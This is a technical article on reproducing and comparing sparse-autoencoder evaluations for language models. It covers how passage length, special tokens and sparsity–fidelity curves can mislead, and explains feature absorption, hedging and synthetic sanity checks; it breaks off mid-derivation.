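In February 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tried to reproduce the figures Bloom had just published for the GPT-2 small SAEs. Marks used Bloom's weights but separate evaluation code, and one result differed so much that one of the two programs seemed to have a serious bug. The comments under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* trace the difference to a setting missing from Bloom's table of results.

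Marks picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random. The first attempt used different text from Bloom's, and the second used OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which Bloom had trained the SAEs:

| Layer | Evaluation | L0 | Explained variance | Live latents | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom | 14.7 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Marks, first text | 17.5 | 92% | 54% | 5.95 |
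| 1 | Marks, OpenWebText | 15 | 95% | 46% | 6.45 |
| 7 | Bloom | 57.3 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 7 | Marks, first text | 65.4 | 82% | 95% | 4.29 |
| 7 | Marks, OpenWebText | 59.2 | 86% | 96% | 4.38 |

GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 nats without an SAE. The layer 1 SAE adds a hardly noticeable 0.03 nats according to Bloom's figures, but more than 3 nats according to Marks's. An increase that large divides the typical probability of the correct token by more than 20.

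### Ruling out explanations

Marks first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a common length. Padding is easy to predict, so counting it lowers the average loss and could have made Bloom's SAEs look better than they were. But Bloom's data seems to have had little padding. The explanation is also unlikely because about 99% of the tokens would have to be padding to shrink a loss increase of 3 nats to 0.03, and the original model's loss would then have been close to zero instead of 3.3.

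Bloom suspected that Marks was reading the wrong activations. Bloom's layer numbers refer to the residual stream as it enters each block, so "layer 1" means the output of the first block, and a program that reads the second block's output would give the SAE the wrong input. But Marks had already checked that nnsight, the library behind the new code, returned the same activations as TransformerLens, the library Bloom's SAEs were built to work with. The similar L0 values also suggested that Marks was reading activations from the right place in the model.

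Bloom then loaded one of Marks's own SAEs and got a high L0 and a large error. Bloom's encoder subtracts the decoder bias from its input, and cancelling that step gave reasonable results. Bloom concluded from this one SAE that Marks's code left out the subtraction, but the code included it. When Bloom tried the same fix on all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs, it helped only some of them.

The two programs differed in several other ways, but none could explain the gap in spliced loss. Bloom had computed explained variance without subtracting the mean, but correcting this barely changed the figures. Most of the seven-point gap at layer 7 therefore had some other cause, which nobody in the discussion identified.

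Marks had counted live latents on only 8,192 tokens. In a sample that size, the average latent fires about 5 times in Bloom's layer 1 SAE and about 19 times in the layer 7 SAE. This explains why the count fell far short at layer 1 but only slightly short at layer 7.

The squared errors weren't comparable either, because Bloom's code divided them by a measure of the activations' spread. Marks thought this measure was the variance, but another reader noticed that the code took a square root before dividing. For an SAE that is already trained, this scaling changes the reported squared error but not L0, explained variance or spliced loss.

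### The cause: passages longer than 128 tokens

Logan Riggs, who had loaded the same SAEs and got results close to Bloom's, found the main cause. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had measured the spliced loss on passages of any length. The SAEs did much worse beyond 128 tokens. When Marks limited the passages to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

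GPT-2's context window holds 1,024 tokens, so seven-eighths of the positions in a full-length passage are later than any the SAEs were trained on. Their L0 and squared error on OpenWebText passages of that length stay normal up to position 128 and then climb steeply, most of all in layers 1 to 4. It is therefore surprising that Marks's L0 values matched Bloom's so closely. Marks's code probably measured L0 on short passages and used long ones only for the spliced loss. If so, the matching L0 was misleading, because it made the two programs appear to be using similar data throughout.

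Bloom had also sampled text from GPT-2 with an SAE in place and found it about as good as usual, which seemed to rule out a loss as high as Marks's. If the samples were short, the SAE would have passed this test despite failing on longer text.

Marks was unsure which figure was fair. The SAEs did well at the task they were trained for, but anyone who used them on ordinary documents would soon have problems. Marks suggested publishing the loss increase both at the training length and on text of any length. This is worth doing for any SAE that other people will use, since they may not know how long its training passages were.

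### Why Marks's own SAEs kept working

Marks had also trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on passages of up to 128 tokens, and the one Marks tested in the same way did not get worse beyond that length. Marks offered two possible reasons. The first is that the models represent position differently. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the residual stream at each of its 1,024 positions, and an SAE trained on 128-token passages is not trained on the other 896. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention blocks by an angle that depends on position and add nothing directly to the residual stream. The second is that Marks's training passages varied in length, with the shorter ones padded on the left.

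Another commenter thought the failure came from combining learned position vectors with short training passages, and that changing either would prevent it. Bloom found this plausible and planned runs with longer passages, but nobody reported a test in the discussion. Unfamiliar position vectors explain the failure well for the SAE at GPT-2's input, but less well for later layers, where activation norms are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of the activation.

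He, Shu and colleagues (2024) provide later evidence in *Llama Scope* from Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model with rotary embeddings. They trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested the layer 15 SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 positions, squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This mild decline at eight times the training length fits the idea that rotary embeddings help. The long documents came from a different collection, so some of the decline may be due to their content. The test didn't cover the spliced loss, where the GPT-2 failure was most obvious.

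### Start-of-text tokens

Longer passages can also lower explained variance when the SAE itself is no worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths. Most of the variance in short passages lay along a single direction, because a few tokens, including the first, have enormous activations there:

| Passage length | Share of variance in the largest direction | Explained variance | Explained variance in all other directions |
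|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 82.2% |

The SAE reconstructs the largest direction almost perfectly. The extreme tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so this direction contributes less to explained variance, which falls by more than nine points. In all the other directions, the SAE did slightly better on long passages than on short ones. In a training log, this harmless drop would look much like the early signs of the GPT-2 failure. Plotting the error by position, without the extreme tokens, would distinguish the two.

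How to exclude those tokens depends on the model. In GPT-2, dropping the first position cut the largest direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%. This also works for Llama-3.1-8B if the tokenizer adds its start-of-text token, but without that token the share fell only from 98% to 91%. For Gemma 2 2B on 128-token passages, the share was 67% after dropping the first position and 15% after removing all special tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed above 99% either way, so its extreme activations must also occur on ordinary tokens.

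*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which trained SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, filtered out activations of extreme length during training. Most of these came from the first token of a passage. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated some of the Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B, each with 50 active latents, removing about 0.8% of the tokens raised explained variance from −2% to 76% at layer 7 but lowered it from 77% to 67% at layer 18. A user who left those tokens in would have thought the layer 7 SAE useless and the layer 18 SAE better than it is.

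The choice of cutoff can also change the result. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't specify one, so the evaluation used 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. All three gave the same result at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removed nothing and gave an explained variance of 93%, compared with 72% for the other two.

Three other releases exclude start, end and padding tokens altogether: *Llama Scope*, *Gemma Scope* (2024) for Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Gemma 3. Anyone who splices in an SAE like these should leave the excluded positions unchanged, because reconstructing them can greatly increase the loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares two SAEs on GPT-2, one trained on all tokens and the other without the extreme ones. Both explained about 91% of the variance on ordinary tokens, but when spliced in at every position,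 the first gave a loss of 4.11 and the second 5.32. Almost all of that 1.2-nat difference comes from a few positions of the kind left out of the second SAE's training.

### Different text, models and precision

The dataset affected the metrics less than passage length did. When Marks switched to OpenWebText, explained variance rose by three points at layer 1 and four at layer 7, and L0 fell by 14% and 9%. The spliced losses on the two datasets can't be compared without the original model's loss on each.

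Published L0 values can be further off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also measured L0 for several releases on 128-token passages from Wikipedia. One *Gemma Scope* SAE labelled 75 had an L0 of 89, and another labelled 36 had an L0 of 35. The *Llama Scope* SAEs, whose thresholds should give an average of 50, had values between 29 and 35. These differences could come from the text, the shorter passages or how the two programs prepare the activations. A TopK SAE for GPT-2 stayed at exactly 32 because L0 is a fixed setting in that type of SAE.

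He and colleagues also tested their SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 4,000 user conversations. They found no significant decline except with the SAEs for the last layer. At layer 15, splicing in the wider SAE increased the loss by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.162 on the base model, with the same L0. They think the increase was smaller because predictions on the new task are less sensitive to the SAE's errors, not because the SAE suits the tuned model better. The loss increase therefore depends partly on how sensitive the model's predictions are on the chosen text, so it can only be used to compare two SAEs on the same model and text.

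Numeric precision seems to matter least. He et al. ran everything in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and cite *Gemma Scope* for the finding that bfloat16 activations perform about as well as 32-bit ones. Totals need more care, because bfloat16 can't represent every whole number above 256 and rounds 256 + 1 back to 256. A counter in this format that goes up by one each time a latent fires would therefore stop at 256.

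### A procedure for reproducing a figure

During the exchange, Marks proposed a check that should come first, which is to run the splicing code with the true activations written back instead of the SAE's reconstructions. The loss should match its original value, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the fault is in the hook or the loss calculation. The GPT-2 case would have passed this check, because the true activations give the right loss at any length, but passing would have narrowed the search to the SAE and the text.

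The remaining steps narrow it further:

1. Run the unmodified model on the evaluation text and compare its loss with the published one. A mismatch here means that the text, tokenization or padding differs.
2. Pass a few identical activation vectors through both versions of the SAE and compare the latents and reconstructions. Marks did this for Bloom's SAEs. It catches mistakes in bias handling and input scaling without running the language model.
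3. Match the dataset, passage length, padding and special tokens to the original evaluation, and compute every metric on the same tokens.
4. Plot squared error, L0 and the loss increase by position. An average over long passages would have hidden the sharp change after 128 tokens.
5. Once the figures match, change one setting at a time to match the intended use.

The number of tokens needed depends on the metric. A few hundred thousand may be enough for average L0 or explained variance, but a count of dead latents can need millions. Recent releases use far more than Marks did. He et al. evaluated on 50 million held-out tokens, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reserved a billion. The latter used passages of 1,024 tokens and took the dataset mean as the baseline for explained variance.

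The table lists what to publish with the results and how each setting can change them:

| Setting to state | What changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Passage length | Spliced loss, squared error, L0 | Up if the SAE fails beyond its training length |
| | Explained variance | Down if the SAE fails, or if extreme tokens become rarer |
| Padding | Original and spliced loss, and the gap between them | Down if padding counts |
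| Start-of-text and other extreme tokens | Explained variance | Usually up if the SAE trained on them; up or down if it didn't |
| | Spliced loss | Up if the SAE replaces tokens it didn't train on |
| Dataset | Explained variance | Usually down on unfamiliar text |
| | L0 and loss increase | Up or down |
| Number of tokens | Live latents | Down with a small sample |
| | Other metrics | Noisier with a small sample |
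| Formula for explained variance | Explained variance | Up without centring; up or down with per-token averaging |
| Ablation baseline | Loss recovered | Up with a more damaging ablation |
| Scaling of squared error | Squared error | Down if averaged over entries |
| Numeric precision | All metrics | Usually small changes, up or down |

Results should also include the exact site and software version, since a mistake in either can change any of the metrics. Neuronpedia lists the site, 128-token context, dataset and number format for Bloom's SAEs, and SAELens has explicit settings for context length, number format and random seed. These settings describe training, and an evaluation may use different values, so its settings should be recorded separately. Warnings about a metric should stay with the numbers, because a reader who sees only the percentage would miss them. For example, Bloom's training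 log, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, includes a note that loss recovered makes residual-stream SAEs look better than they are.

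## Comparing training runs, and how worse latents can score better

Two runs can be hard to rank even when they are evaluated with the same code, text and passage length, because an SAE nearly always reconstructs better when it can use more latents per token. An SAE with an L0 of 60 and an explained variance of 80% may come from a worse design than one with an L0 of 40 and an explained variance of 78%. Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of sparsity and compare the curves of reconstruction quality against L0.

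### Drawing a sparsity–fidelity curve

A sparsity–fidelity curve plots a measure of reconstruction, such as explained variance or loss recovered, against L0, with one point per finished run. Suppose design A explains 78% of the variance at an L0 of 40 and 85% at 80, while design B explains 80% at 60. Interpolating between A's two runs on a logarithmic L0 scale gives about 82% at 60, two percentage points above B. Comparing B only with A's sparser run would wrongly favor B.

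The curve also shows how many latents each design needs to reach a given quality, which is how Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with classic ones.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, plus baselines trained in the same way. Many test scores rise or fall with L0, so a design tested at a single value can score well because of its sparsity. For SAEBench, they targeted six L0 values, doubling from 20 to 640, and trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Designs that use a sparsity penalty can miss their target, so plots should show scores against the L0 measured after training.

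Dictionary size has to match as well. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries generally recovered more of the loss, so a new design with 65,000 latents will tend to beat an old one with 16,000 even if the design contributes nothing. Training both SAEs on the same number of tokens still takes more compute for the larger one, because compute grows in proportion to dictionary size. Someone choosing how to spend a fixed compute budget would need to give the smaller SAE more tokens.

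Karvonen's group also tested SAEs partway through training. Most scores improved mainly in the first 50 million tokens and slowly after that, so a small difference between an unfinished run and a finished one may come from training length rather than design.

Curves like these have been the main argument for new designs. Karvonen et al. list Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs among recent proposals and observe that most such work aimed at better reconstruction for a given L0, while results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary. Choosing a design this way can mislead, because the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given L0 may not be the one closest to the model's features. This can happen in at least three ways.

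### Feature absorption

Absorption can happen when one feature implies another. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". "Short" starts with S, so both latents should fire on it.

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ a perpendicular direction for "short", both of length one. The activation is $f_1$ on other words that start with S and $f_1 + f_2$ on "short". The SAE can save an activation by pointing the "short" latent along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which covers both features at once:

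| Decoder directions | Latents active on "short" | Sum of their activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

For this to work, the "starts with S" latent has to stay off on "short". This can be done with encoder weights of $f_1 - f_2$, which give 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". The latent's decoder direction doesn't change.

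The second dictionary has a lower L0, a lower L1 penalty and the same perfect reconstruction. A TopK run has no penalty to reduce, but the SAE can use the freed place for another feature and lower its error. Either way, the run moves to a better position on the curve. But the "starts with S" latent has become an unreliable detector. It might fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, and a reader who looked only at the passages where it fires would see nothing wrong.

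Spelling is a convenient way to measure absorption because the correct answer is known for every token. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used first letters to test the Gemma Scope SAEs and found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser ones. Its original method required evidence that the absorbing latent affected the model's answers in a spelling task. The method fails in later layers because the model has already moved the information to another token.

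Karvonen's group therefore changed the method for SAEBench. They train a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's activations to find the direction for each letter, and then identify the main latents for that letter. For each word where the main latents account for too little of the letter's direction and other latents make up for it, the score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

where $M$ is the main latents' contribution along the probe direction and $A$ is the contribution of the others. The score for "short" in the example is 1, because the "short" latent supplies all of it. If the "starts with S" latent still fired weakly and supplied a quarter, the score would be 0.75. The benchmark averages over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

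Dead latents can distort this test. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed less prone to absorption than other designs. When the SAEBench team retrained them with a better recipe, they had the highest absorption of any design. The team attributed the earlier result to a high share of dead latents. This makes sense if absorption increases with dictionary size, since an SAE with few live latents is effectively a small one and has fewer specific latents to do the absorbing. A run with many dead latents can therefore score well on a test meant to catch faults that the log misses, so the dead-latent count should accompany any absorption score.

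### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem, which occurs when a dictionary is too small for all the features. A latent can then reduce the reconstruction error by taking in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Suppose the SAE has a single latent. A general feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with a more specific feature $f_2$ on another 10%, and the remaining tokens contain neither. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses all of $f_2$ in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting it to $0.957f_1 + 0.290f_2$ gives an error of 0.084 on the first group and 0.445 on the second. The average is then

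$$0.3 \times 0.084 + 0.1 \times 0.445 = 0.070$$

The tilted latent fires on the same 40% of tokens, so L0 is unchanged, and the error is 30% lower. But the latent no longer represents $f_1$ alone. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for every mixture of the two features in this setting, and the loss was lowest at a point between them, with or without an L1 penalty.

They also trained one-latent SAEs on artificial data to see which kinds of correlation matter. When $f_2$ merely tended to occur with $f_1$, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing, because the tilted latent also fired on tokens with $f_2$ alone. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of $f_2$, and a stronger penalty didn't help. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder bias pointed along $f_2$ with a length of 0.2, equal to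 the frequency of $f_2$. The bias can hedge too because it is in effect a latent that is always on.

Absorption and hedging can look alike to someone inspecting a latent, but they respond in opposite ways to dictionary size:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded by | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Requires | One feature that implies another | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
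| Effect on a latent | Encoder and decoder differ | Encoder and decoder change together |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

In language models, the group had to test for hedging indirectly. They took a trained SAE, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million tokens. They gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, that part should shrink once the feature has its own latent, so the old latent's direction should change along the directions of the new latents. The group measured this change and subtracted the value that random directions would give.

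On Gemma 2 2B, the movement declined with dictionary size. It was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. L0 had a minor effect by comparison. The test can't rule out other reasons for old latents to shift towards new ones, although the trend with dictionary size is the one expected from the artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* provides a more direct check because its features are known. Strengthening the correlations between those features raised explained variance but slightly reduced how well the latents detected the true features.

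### When L0 is too low

A dictionary can be large enough and still learn mixtures if too few of its latents can fire at once. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each of two perpendicular features of length one but can use only one latent per token. The correct dictionary has to leave out a feature whenever both are present. Now leave the second latent alone and point the first along $(2f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{5}$:

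| Features present | Share of tokens | Error, correct dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 30% | 0 | 0.2 |
| $f_2$ only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.20** | **0.10** |

Both dictionaries have an average L0 of 0.6, compared with 0.8 features per token in the data. The mixed dictionary has half the error of the correct one.

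*Sparse but Wrong* proves a general version for TopK SAEs that have no biases and use the same weights for the encoder and decoder. If the features are perpendicular and some input contains more than $k$ of them, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

The paper then tests trained SAEs on artificial data. The smallest experiment has five features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary but drifted away from it, until the latents for the other four features each contained some of the first. When the correlation was negative, those latents contained a negative amount of the first feature instead,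 and when there was no correlation, the features didn't mix. Negative mixing could be common in language models, where most topics exclude most others. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry with a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered every feature. At 18, it learned some mixtures but also many correct latents. At 5, mixing affected every latent, especially those for common features. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0.

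On a sparsity–fidelity curve, the trained SAEs score better than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. Someone relying on the plot would therefore reject a training method that found exactly the right features in favor of one that didn't. At an L0 of 11 or more, the correct dictionary can reconstruct everything and no longer looks worse, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for a real language model.

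If L0 starts too low, correcting it later in training may not repair the latents. When L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong, whereas when it started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, the SAE still learned the right features. This is a reason to approach the target L0 from above, which gradually raising an L1 penalty already does.

### Using the decoder to choose L0

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to detect this mixing without knowing the true features. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The proposed metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $M$ latents:

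$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

Two latents for perpendicular features have a similarity of 0. If each also contains a shared third feature with weight 0.3, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The user trains SAEs at several L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{dec}$. In the experiment with 50 features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave much the same result, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

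The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own, as hedging predicts. Reusing a good L0 from one dictionary for a much larger one would therefore be a mistake.

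The paper's language-model experiments use SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compare $c_{dec}$ with sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at an L0 just above that. The paper estimates that a suitable L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs it surveyed had an L0 below 100.

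The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 harms the latents, but weaker evidence for any particular L0. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{dec}$ was nearly flat over a wide range, and the paper recommends using it to rule out values that are clearly too low rather than to find an exact optimum. The probes at layer 12 could use 16 latents at once, so their peak doesn't show that individual latents are cleanest at that L0. There may also be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely.

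Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that the best L0 varied by task, and they suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret, but two of their tests of whether concepts are cleanly separated favoured values above 400. They suspected that high sparsity forces several concepts into each active latent, which is close to the explanation in *Sparse but Wrong*. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because *Sparse but Wrong* aims to avoid these mixtures, while Karvonen and colleagues also considered how easy the latents are to interpret.

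SAEBench's main comparison uses the same layer of the same model as the estimate of 200 to 250. Below an L0 of 100, its designs were clearly separated, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal (which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty) and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, all but P-anneal and ReLU performed about equally well. If the estimate is roughly right, the curves distinguish designs mainly in the range where good reconstruction is least reliable as a sign of good latents.

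### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE gives up some reconstruction in order to prevent absorption. It sorts its latents into nested groups, for example the first 4,096, the first 8,192 and all 16,384, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. With $\hat{x}_m$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the training loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

plus any sparsity penalty. If the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" latent must fire on "short", because nothing else in that group can supply the first-letter direction.

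SAEBench compared this design with the six others in a set of more than 200 SAEs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven on the curve at low L0. Yet within the usual L0 range they scored best on avoiding absorption and on three tests of whether concepts have separate latents. The goal in one of those tests is to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Matryoshka SAEs were also close to the best on sparse probing. On absorption and one of the separation tests, they led the other designs by 30% to 40%.

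The metrics also conflicted as dictionaries grew. For most designs, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with size, while absorption got worse. In Matryoshka SAEs, absorption increased only slightly, and scores for separating concepts generally improved. A user who watched only loss recovered would keep enlarging an ordinary SAE without noticing that more of its general latents were being absorbed.

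Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead at L0 values above 200, and their advantage in removing an unwanted concept from a classifier didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen's group thinks this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly. The tests are also noisy, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits several of them against synthetic data with known features.

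None of SAEBench's eight tests measures hedging directly, which matters because Matryoshka SAEs are more susceptible to it. Each inner group is a small dictionary that has to reconstruct the whole input, so mixing a little of "short" and of every other common S word into its "starts with S" latent reduces its reconstruction error. Chanin's group found that changing the weight of each group's loss gives a better balance between absorption and hedging but eliminates neither. According to the SAELens documentation, very narrow inner groups call for caution, and Matryoshka SAEs take longer to train.

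Synthetic data can test for both faults at once, because a latent that absorbs or hedges matches its true feature less well. *SynthSAEBench* trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 known features, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, both in direction and in when they fired, despite poor explained variance. This supports the SAEBench result, but only for features that are single directions arranged in the kind of hierarchy Matryoshka SAEs were designed for.

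### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Matching-pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step, while a matching-pursuit SAE picks them one at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. It has no separate encoder, and each choice depends on what it has already subtracted. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for this procedure because it can extract correlated features.

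*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) reports that matching pursuit SAEs achieved impressive explained variance on language models but took about 24 hours to train on 300 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* reports that the same SAEs scored poorly on SAEBench. According to the SAELens manual, the design can be an estimated 10 to 100 times slower than a standard SAE, and better explained variance for a given L0 "does not necessarily mean a better SAE".

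In *SynthSAEBench*, matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five designs compared, but their latents matched the true features poorly. The benchmark then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more, which made reconstruction harder for every other design. With more overlap, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features even less well. They seem to use latents for features that aren't present but happen to point in a helpful direction. If so, a more flexible encoder can improve the curve by exploiting these chance alignments.

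Ordinary designs can also reach high explained variance with a poor dictionary. In a separate synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found several designs that explained 67% to 73% of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

### What the curve is still good for

Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity–fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient". One reason to keep using it is that an SAE that leaves out much of the activation probably also leaves out things the model uses, however readable its latents are. Large differences on the curve also agreed with other tests in SAEBench. ReLU SAEs were worst at recovering the loss, and they also did worse than every other design on absorption and on the three tests of separate concepts. However, large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best when a probe could use only a single latent.

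Small differences were much less informative. For example, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs, but P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, the sparsity and reconstruction measurements needed for the curve took about 9 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 110 minutes for the full set of tests.

But "necessary" is too strong at low L0 if *Sparse but Wrong* is right that the correct dictionary would score badly there. It is safer to reject runs that score far below others with the same L0 and dictionary size, and to treat runs within a few points of each other as tied. It also helps to extend the sweep to an L0 of several hundred and compute $c_{dec}$ for each run. $c_{dec}$ needs only the decoder weights, and it can reveal whether the sparsest SAEs reconstruct well because their latents are mixed.

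## Testing the metrics against known answers and random dictionaries

Small worked examples of absorption and low L0 prove that a wrong dictionary can score well, but they don't show how often trained SAEs end up with one. Researchers can test this by generating data from features they have chosen and checking whether SAEs with good scores have learned those features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can still limit what an SAE trained on one can learn, for example by fixing some of its weights at random values, and see whether its scores fall. If they hardly fall, a good score is poor evidence that an SAE learned anything from training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses both methods.

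### Recovering 3,200 known features

In the synthetic test, the true features are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each sample is a weighted sum of its active features, 20 on average. The researchers trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

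In a second version, the features had more realistic frequencies, ranging from one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is the experiment's best evidence against explained variance, because designs with the same score differed roughly fivefold in recovery.

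The share of features recovered understates how useful these SAEs are for some purposes. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features can therefore describe much of the data. But it would be little use for finding rare features, which is often the reason for training a large dictionary.

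### Whether the task is solvable

With 32 times as many features as dimensions, the data might simply be too crowded for any method. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most $K$ of $N$ features are active and their directions are known, then $M$ dimensions are enough to work out which ones are active, with high probability, when

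$$M > C\,K \ln(N/K)$$

for some constant $C$. Here $K \ln(N/K)$ is 20 × ln 160, or about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. The test is therefore borderline even if $C$ is 1, and almost half of the samples have more than 20 active features.

However, the condition applies to decoding a single sample, while an SAE learns its directions from millions of samples. TopK scored 99.9% on the version with equal frequencies, so the directions can be learned from that data, and the other three designs must have failed there for another reason. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies the same limit only on average.

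O'Neill's group also proved that a standard SAE encoder can't decode every sparse combination correctly, even when the problem is solvable. The encoder's values before the cutoff are a linear function of only $M$ numbers, and the encoder then applies the cutoff to each latent separately. Even an SAE with perfect decoder directions would therefore sometimes fire the wrong latents, so a synthetic test should score directions and firings separately.

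### What a random dictionary would explain

An explained variance of 67% sounds respectable, but a dictionary that has learned nothing can come close to it here. Suppose an SAE has $M$ random directions and uses the $k$ that are best aligned with each activation vector. Let $b^2$ be the average squared cosine similarity between the vector and those $k$ directions. When the SAE adds them up, their components along the vector reinforce each other, while the rest point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With the best overall scaling, the explained variance is about

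$$\frac{k b^2}{k b^2 + 1 - b^2}$$

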